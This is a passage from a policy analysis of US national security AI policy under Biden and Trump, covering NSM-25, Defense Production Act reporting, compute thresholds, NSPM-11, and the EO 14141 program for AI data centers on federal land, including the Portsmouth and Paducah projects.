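The economic assessment came late. Officials had been subsidizing chips for two years and restricting exports for almost as long when Biden ordered a study of where the country's advantage came from. CSIS pointed out that the memorandum directs officials to "coordinate" on permits because Congress and state and local governments control much of the money and many of the rules. Three months after the memorandum, Biden turned to federal land in EO 14141.

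The memorandum also treated espionage as a threat to the US lead in AI. It directed intelligence officials to review their priorities and list the points in the AI supply chain that foreign governments could most plausibly disrupt. It also directed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or other secrets.

For safety, Biden relied on the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. It became the government's main contact for AI developers. Within 180 days, it was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts on their own. Developers took part voluntarily. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were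 to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so most of its work fell to the next administration. The visa meeting and the review of intelligence priorities were due after 90 days, and the economic assessment and the first model tests after 180.

### Rules for the government's own use

The same day, the White House published a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to remove a human from steps critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. It allowed them to use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained supervisors.

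A longer list covered "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using AI in these ways, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and decide who was accountable for the results. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon directive.

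Sullivan defended these rules at the National Defense University as a way to speed up AI adoption. He argued that people are slower to try a system if they doubt its safety or reliability, and that early railroad safety standards had let trains run faster by increasing confidence and compatibility. He worried that the United States could have the best models and still lose to a rival that deployed AI sooner. CSIS added that government employees often avoid new tools because they fear breaking a rule they don't know about, and that a clear list of what is allowed removes some of that fear.

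Sullivan's argument that rules can speed up adoption is plausible for an agency that has none, but he supported it with an analogy rather than evidence from agencies. The framework also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" for up to a year, with renewals, so its drafters expected some safeguards to slow work down. Rules may still speed up adoption overall even if they delay particular projects.

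### Did Biden stretch the Defense Production Act?

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the reporting duty went beyond what the Defense Production Act allows. The act lets a president demand information needed for its "enforcement or administration", and its purpose is to keep essential goods available for national defense. Earlier presidents had used the act to get ventilators made and to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. AI was not in short supply, so in Mehra's view the reports did not serve the act's purpose. Mehra adds that courts might have applied the major questions doctrine, which makes them reluctant to find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political significance.

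The clause that Mehra quotes also allows the president to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. That is a better basis for the order, and Commerce placed its proposed rule among its existing regulations for surveys of the industrial base. But red-team results describe a model's dangers more than an industry's capacity, so the clause covers them less clearly than it covers the cluster reports. Mehra also links the reporting duty to goals such as labeling AI content and preventing bias, but those come from the order's opening sections, and the reporting section is mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and theft.

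Other lawyers disagreed about how much authority the act provided. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, described the part Biden used, Title VII, as a "potpourri" of administrative provisions that Congress never meant to be a major source of power. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, ranked the act among the most promising existing laws for overseeing AI. After reading the public comments on Commerce's proposed rule, the Institute for Law & AI thought a court challenge was unlikely.

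In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over safety guardrails. Biden's order "cuts both ways" for the company, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), because it set a precedent for applying the act to AI developers but only demanded information. Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, the act's main power to compel companies, a step Lawfare called an enormous escalation. The fear that Biden's order would lead to broader use of the act had some basis, though a later administration could have tried Title I without his example.

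### Compute thresholds and the cost of reporting

Omaar (2024) criticized computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Such thresholds measure the computing power used to train a model rather than its capabilities, which determine how dangerous it is. NSM-25 itself lists "compounding algorithmic improvements" among the causes of AI progress, and better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

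Defenders can answer that before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it discovers many of a model's abilities only afterward. A government that wants early notice therefore needs something it can measure in advance. Biden also defined dual-use models by their abilities, used computing power as a temporary test, and told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. Officials set a lower threshold for biological models, which shows they knew that the number of operations alone was a poor guide to risk. I think the threshold was reasonable for deciding who should report, but it would have been a much weaker measure of which models were safe.

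Mehra also objected to the cost, arguing that companies would need specialists to prepare the disclosures and that the work could delay products while China caught up. Mehra acknowledged having no dollar figures. The thresholds limited the burden to companies that could afford enormous training runs, and quarterly reporting is a small task compared with training such a model. Mehra also suggested that Trump could lawfully require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter cyberattacks, which might well cost more than filing reports.

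### Secrecy and self-policing

Civil liberties groups worry about the use of AI by agencies that work in secret. *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI*, from the privacy organization EPIC, noted that both documents promised to protect privacy and civil rights. But enforcement was weak, because the agencies' own officials assessed the risks, checked compliance and granted waivers. The chief AI officer, who could waive safeguards, was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Oversight officials reported to the agency's head or principal deputy, and the framework gave nobody outside government a right to sue.

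Some of the prohibitions were also narrow. The framework banned AI that "unlawfully" suppresses free speech, so it covered only conduct that was already illegal. The ban on tracking people "based solely" on their exercise of rights left room for tracking if an agency could name a second reason.

The administration built in some checks on waivers. Chief AI officers could not delegate the power to grant them, and had to report each one to the department's head and the national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers every year. The public would have learned how often agencies set safeguards aside, but not which safeguards or for what systems. The need for some secrecy in intelligence work does not explain why the official promoting AI should also grant the waivers.

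### What Trump revoked, kept and dropped

Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Days later, in EO 14179, the White House told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. NSM-25 remained in force until June 5, 2026, when Trump replaced it and its associated guidance with NSPM-11, a shorter memorandum in which he accused earlier administrations of slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy." He offered no more evidence for this than Sullivan had for the opposite claim about safeguards.

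The table compares the main provisions of the two memorandums. The newer memorandum's provisions are taken from the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026).

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | Simpler contracts so that more companies can compete | Faster buying of the newest models from several companies |
| Government computing | Facilities able to run frontier AI, where appropriate | A plan for secure AI computing facilities and a test range |
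| Theft of AI | Intelligence priority and help for companies | Security partnerships with willing companies |
| Testing | Voluntary tests before public release, plus agencies' own tests | Agencies' own tests; no mention of the AI Safety Institute |
| Limits on use | Detailed public lists of prohibited and high-impact uses | General principles, with a new policy due in 90 days |
| Skilled immigration | National security priority | Not mentioned |
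| Faster permits and public investment in AI companies | Included | Not mentioned |

NSPM-11 kept most of the plan for getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies, but dropped most of the plan for strengthening the wider American industry. Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, whose department had been central to NSM-25. The new text still requires agencies to respect privacy and civil liberties and holds commanders responsible for doing so. It does not repeat the rule about keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, though other policies may still require that. The replacement rules, due in early September 2026, could restore some of the old limits.

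Trump also added a requirement that agencies make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These requirements came less than four months after Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic, which suggests a connection, though the memorandum does not name any company.

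### The race with China

Critics of both administrations fear that treating AI as a race makes it more dangerous, because a country afraid of falling behind will skip tests that might delay it. This criticism could apply to NSM-25. It warned that losing the technological edge would harm American security and erode safety and human rights worldwide, and it left developers free to refuse the government's safety tests.

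Sullivan replied in 2024 that the United States could compete with China and still cooperate on risk. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI safety, and China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. CSIS thought the framework's nuclear rule had probably come up in Geneva too. These were real steps, but none required a company in either country to test a model before releasing it.

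By October 2026 Sullivan was giving the danger more weight. At a Harvard forum on October 5, he estimated the American lead in frontier AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead mostly to chips. China makes only about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, but by his account smuggling and remote access to computers abroad bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. EO 14110 was meant to address part of the remote-access problem. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

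Sullivan then said that perhaps the most important race was "avoiding a race to the bottom," in which each side is too intent on winning to take the necessary safety measures. In 2022 he had wanted as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The two positions are compatible if the leader uses its extra time for safety, but six months is not much time, and neither EO 14110 nor NSM-25 gave the government a way to make companies use it for that purpose. Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement to slow frontier development, though he expected that the two governments would eventually have to negotiate.

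## The January 2025 order on AI data centers on federal land

Biden signed EO 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He wanted companies to build the most powerful AI data centers in the United States and run them at full capacity by the end of 2027. The largest AI companies could raise the money much faster than they could get electricity, a grid connection or permits.

The biggest AI campuses now being planned would each use several gigawatts. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* includes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by the end of the decade.

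Before a data center of this size can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to approve the connection, and nearby lines and substations may need upgrades. Any new power plant needs its own connection. The developer may also need permits from different agencies covering air pollution, wetlands and endangered species. In NSM-25 Biden had only told officials to coordinate on permits, but in EO 14141 he offered land that the executive branch already controlled.

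### The timetable

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Defense and Energy departments to each find, if possible, at least three sites for frontier AI data centers by February 28, 2025. A frontier AI data center is one that can develop a model about as advanced as the best of its time. The Interior Department had until March 15 to find federal land for clean power plants to supply the data centers.

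The two departments were to open a public competition by March 31, close it within 30 days and announce winners by June 30. Biden wanted agencies to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. Winners would aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and to reach full capacity by December 31, 2027.

Applicants had a month to prepare plans for financing, construction, AI training, security, labor standards and the eventual removal of the buildings. Officials would then evaluate the proposals against sixteen criteria.

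### What a developer owed in return

Winners would lease the land and own what they built on it. Biden told the two departments to write these terms into the leases:

- The developer paid market rent and every cost the project caused, including environmental reviews, new power lines and decommissioning.
- It bought enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour.
- It followed federal security standards for protecting the site and the model weights, reported its investors, and limited the role of anyone officials considered a security risk.
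- It signed an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations of the models it developed or ran there.
- It gave the government access to those models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates.
- It planned to offer startups and small firms any computing power not dedicated to frontier training or other obligations.
- It bought an "appropriate share" of its leading-edge logic chips from American fabs, or drew up a plan to qualify such chips for its data centers.

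The safety agreement was stricter than the voluntary testing in NSM-25, because a company that wanted the land had to sign it, but it gave the institute no power to stop a release. The chip clause would have brought customers to the fabs that the CHIPS Act subsidized, but Biden let officials decide what share was appropriate.

### Matching clean power hour by hour

Many companies that claim to run on clean energy match their electricity use with clean generation over a whole year. Matching it every hour is much harder. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts around the clock, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. A solar farm producing 300 megawatts for eight hours also generates 2,400 megawatt-hours, so the daily totals match. But the farm supplies power only during those eight hours. For the other sixteen, the data center needs 1,600 megawatt-hours from other sources, quite possibly gas or coal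 plants.

Batteries can store the surplus for use at night. If they return 85 percent of the energy they store, the solar farm has to grow to about 335 megawatts, assuming every day is sunny. A 100-megawatt nuclear or geothermal plant running constantly could supply the same power without batteries. Biden also counted gas plants as clean if they captured and permanently stored at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The power had to be deliverable to the data center, so a company could not meet the rule with a wind farm on an unconnected grid.

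This rule was the hardest to meet by 2027. Biden also asked for a list of sites where new nuclear plants could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035, eight years after the data centers were supposed to open. The first developers would have had to rely mostly on solar, wind, batteries and perhaps geothermal energy.

### Power lines and permits

Biden told the Energy Department to collect reports from grid companies on spare capacity and to list underused connection points within 120 days. A data center near one of these points could open sooner, because it would need fewer new lines. He also told the department to use its existing powers to plan and finance transmission upgrades, and to consider designating special corridors for new lines around the sites.

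Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, were another concern. Biden told the energy secretary to consider buying them in advance and selling them later, so that American manufacturers would be sure enough of demand to expand. He also asked agencies with lending programs to check whether they could support the sites or their suppliers.

To speed up permits, the Defense Department was to lead a single environmental review of the effects that AI data centers have in common. Reviews of individual sites could then build on it. Agencies would assign dedicated staff, and the Army Corps of Engineers would give the sites priority for wetlands permits. Developers still had to comply with environmental law, and Biden repeatedly qualified the deadlines with phrases such as "as soon as feasible."

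### Does AI need public help?

There is a good case that AI is foundational and strategic, as Sullivan's test requires, but it is hard to argue that the largest companies invest too little in it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026), mostly with their own money. Some of that had nothing to do with AI, but the total is more than ten times the $39 billion that Congress provided in incentives for chip factories.

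Help with land and permits is different from help with money, because even a company with $100 billion needs the government to issue it a wetlands permit or lease it a nuclear site. Biden also charged developers market rent and the cost of the reviews, so the test's limit on public spending does not rule out this help. But the rent on an old uranium site may not reflect the advantage of getting electricity two years before rivals, which is a good reason to ask developers for something more in return.

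Several lease terms required things that companies have too little reason to provide on their own. If a rival government steals a model's weights, the whole country may suffer, but the developer bears only part of the loss. Companies also bear only part of the harm from their carbon emissions. Juhász and colleagues use this kind of market failure to justify industrial policy, and it justifies the lease terms better than it justifies giving AI companies money.

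Buying transformers would have put public money at risk, but it fits the test fairly well because a manufacturer may hesitate to build a factory for a boom that could end. Biden told officials to check first how much of American suppliers' capacity was already in use.

### Trump's replacement

Trump left the order in force for six months, then revoked it on July 23, 2025, through EO 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He kept the offer of federal land and the push for faster permits, but dropped the clean-power rule, the safety agreement, the help for small firms and the demand for American chips. His order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power equipment as eligible for support, but not wind or solar.

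Trump also told the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. A data center can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost will not normally trigger an environmental review on its own.

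Trump's approach is harder to justify under Sullivan's test than Biden's, because a sponsor that can commit $500 million is not obviously short of capital. The case is better for suppliers of grid equipment, which can also qualify. Trump's order provides no new money and is subject to congressional appropriations.

The Energy Department has meanwhile lent heavily to electricity producers. In February 2026 it closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which it expects to add more than 16 gigawatts of supply. It had already lent Constellation $1 billion to help reopen a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. These companies serve many kinds of customers, so the loans help data centers only indirectly.

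### What is happening at the sites

The Energy Department continued selecting sites after Trump revoked Biden's order. It had published a list of 16 candidates in April 2025, while the order was still in force. The day after the revocation, it chose four of its properties: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). MeriTalk reported that officials considered them "well-situated for large-scale data centers."

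The first big project went to a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, plans to build 10 gigawatts of data centers there through its subsidiary SB Energy. Under a trade agreement, Japan is providing $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

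At Paducah, another former enrichment plant, the investment firm Brookfield would build the data centers and NextEra would build the power supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the cost at more than $100 billion, all privately funded. At Savannah River, the department has picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease, World Nuclear News reports in *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). At Oak Ridge, the department solicited proposals and then stopped accepting them, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in July 2026 describes projects in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina, but none in Idaho.

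| Site | Developer | Plan | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW of data centers, 9.2 GW of gas power | Grading a limited area in November 2026; first 800 MW due to open in phases from 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra | 1.8 GW of data centers, 2 GW of gas power, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | State regulators must approve the power contract; completion due in 2031 |
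| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Data center with 2 GW of on-site power | Lease negotiations from July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Private data centers on two proposed sites | Department not accepting proposals as of August 2026 |

It is unclear how much of the Portsmouth project will be on federal land. SB Energy's first permit applications covered more than 1,000 acres of private property outside the old plant. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reports that the company has since cut that to less than 500 acres, partly to avoid a cultural site. The change also delayed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. SB Energy expects to start building the first 800 megawatts before the end of 2026. It says its application does not cover every part of the project. If much of the campus ends up on private land, the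 government's help with power, permits and Japanese money will have mattered more than the site it offered.

### Conditions and deadlines

The most obvious objection to Biden's order is that its terms were too demanding, since a company could build on private land without sharing its computing power, signing an agreement with the AI Safety Institute or matching its hourly electricity use with clean power. Defenders can point out that applying was voluntary, and that the two secretaries could relax many of the terms if they judged that national security or the public interest required it.

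The 2027 target was probably too ambitious under any rules. Trump's program has none of Biden's clean-power rules, yet the first phase at Portsmouth will open in 2028 at the earliest and Paducah will not be finished until 2031. This is imperfect evidence about whether Biden's conditions would have caused delay, since the department did not ask for offers at Paducah until November 2025, almost eight months after Biden's competition would have opened.

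Every deadline in the order also fell after Biden left office, the first 39 days after Trump's inauguration. Biden had no way to make Trump keep the terms, and a company planning a 2027 opening had good reason to doubt they would last. If Biden had signed the order a year earlier, officials could at least have awarded leases before he left. Leases are contracts, so a new president cannot revoke them as easily as an order.

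### Electricity bills, pollution and local taxes

Biden told officials to favor sites near communities that wanted a data center and to avoid places where air pollution already posed an above-average cancer risk. Under Trump, officials have used federal land partly to "overcome growing local opposition," according to a news summary in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

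Biden and Trump both wanted companies, not households, to pay for new power lines. Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge asks technology companies to supply their own electricity and cover grid upgrades, and SB Energy has promised $4.2 billion for transmission in Ohio. But Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the existing grid will supply most of the power for the first 800 megawatts at Portsmouth. Until the new plants open, the data centers will compete with other customers for the same electricity. Biden's rule would have required new supply from the day the data centers started running.

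The two orders differ most on pollution. The Portsmouth developers want Ohio's approval for a 1.7-gigawatt gas plant, the first of several. It could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). At the same rate, all 9.2 gigawatts would emit about 49 million tons a year. The surrounding county has the ninth-highest cancer rate in Ohio, though many factors besides air pollution affect the rate. Gearino (2026) reports in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that some analysts also doubt that a gas project this large is a good idea.

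Local governments are also offering help. A term sheet from Pike County (2026) would exempt each Portsmouth data center building from property tax for 15 years. In return, schools and local agencies would get $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 buildings, and about $81 million less for each one it leaves out. The county does not estimate the taxes it would give up, so residents cannot tell whether this is a good bargain. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that officials finished the document at 1:30 a.m. on November 18, 2026, and county commissioners approved it that day. The terms are not binding, and the county has asked for public comments before it signs a final agreement.

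### Public land for a few large companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, has warned in its work on AI industrial policy that public support can entrench the dominant firms. Federal sites are an obvious case, because few companies can afford to use them. The Paducah project will cost more than $55 billion per gigawatt, including its power supply. At that price, even a 100-megawatt data center would cost over $5 billion.

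Biden tried to spread the sites among more companies. He told officials to consult the attorney general about competition, consider whether an applicant already had a federal site, and choose at least one group of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified one applied. These measures might have worked, but they would not have made the data centers any cheaper.

Events at Portsmouth support the critics. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 of the 10 gigawatts for 20 years. Nvidia, which will supply the computing hardware, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and helping to guarantee its credit. Trump's order does not require any of the computing power to be shared with smaller firms. Biden's did, but the requirement covered only capacity that the owner had not set aside for frontier training or other obligations, and a company like OpenAI could probably use all of its capacity for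 training.
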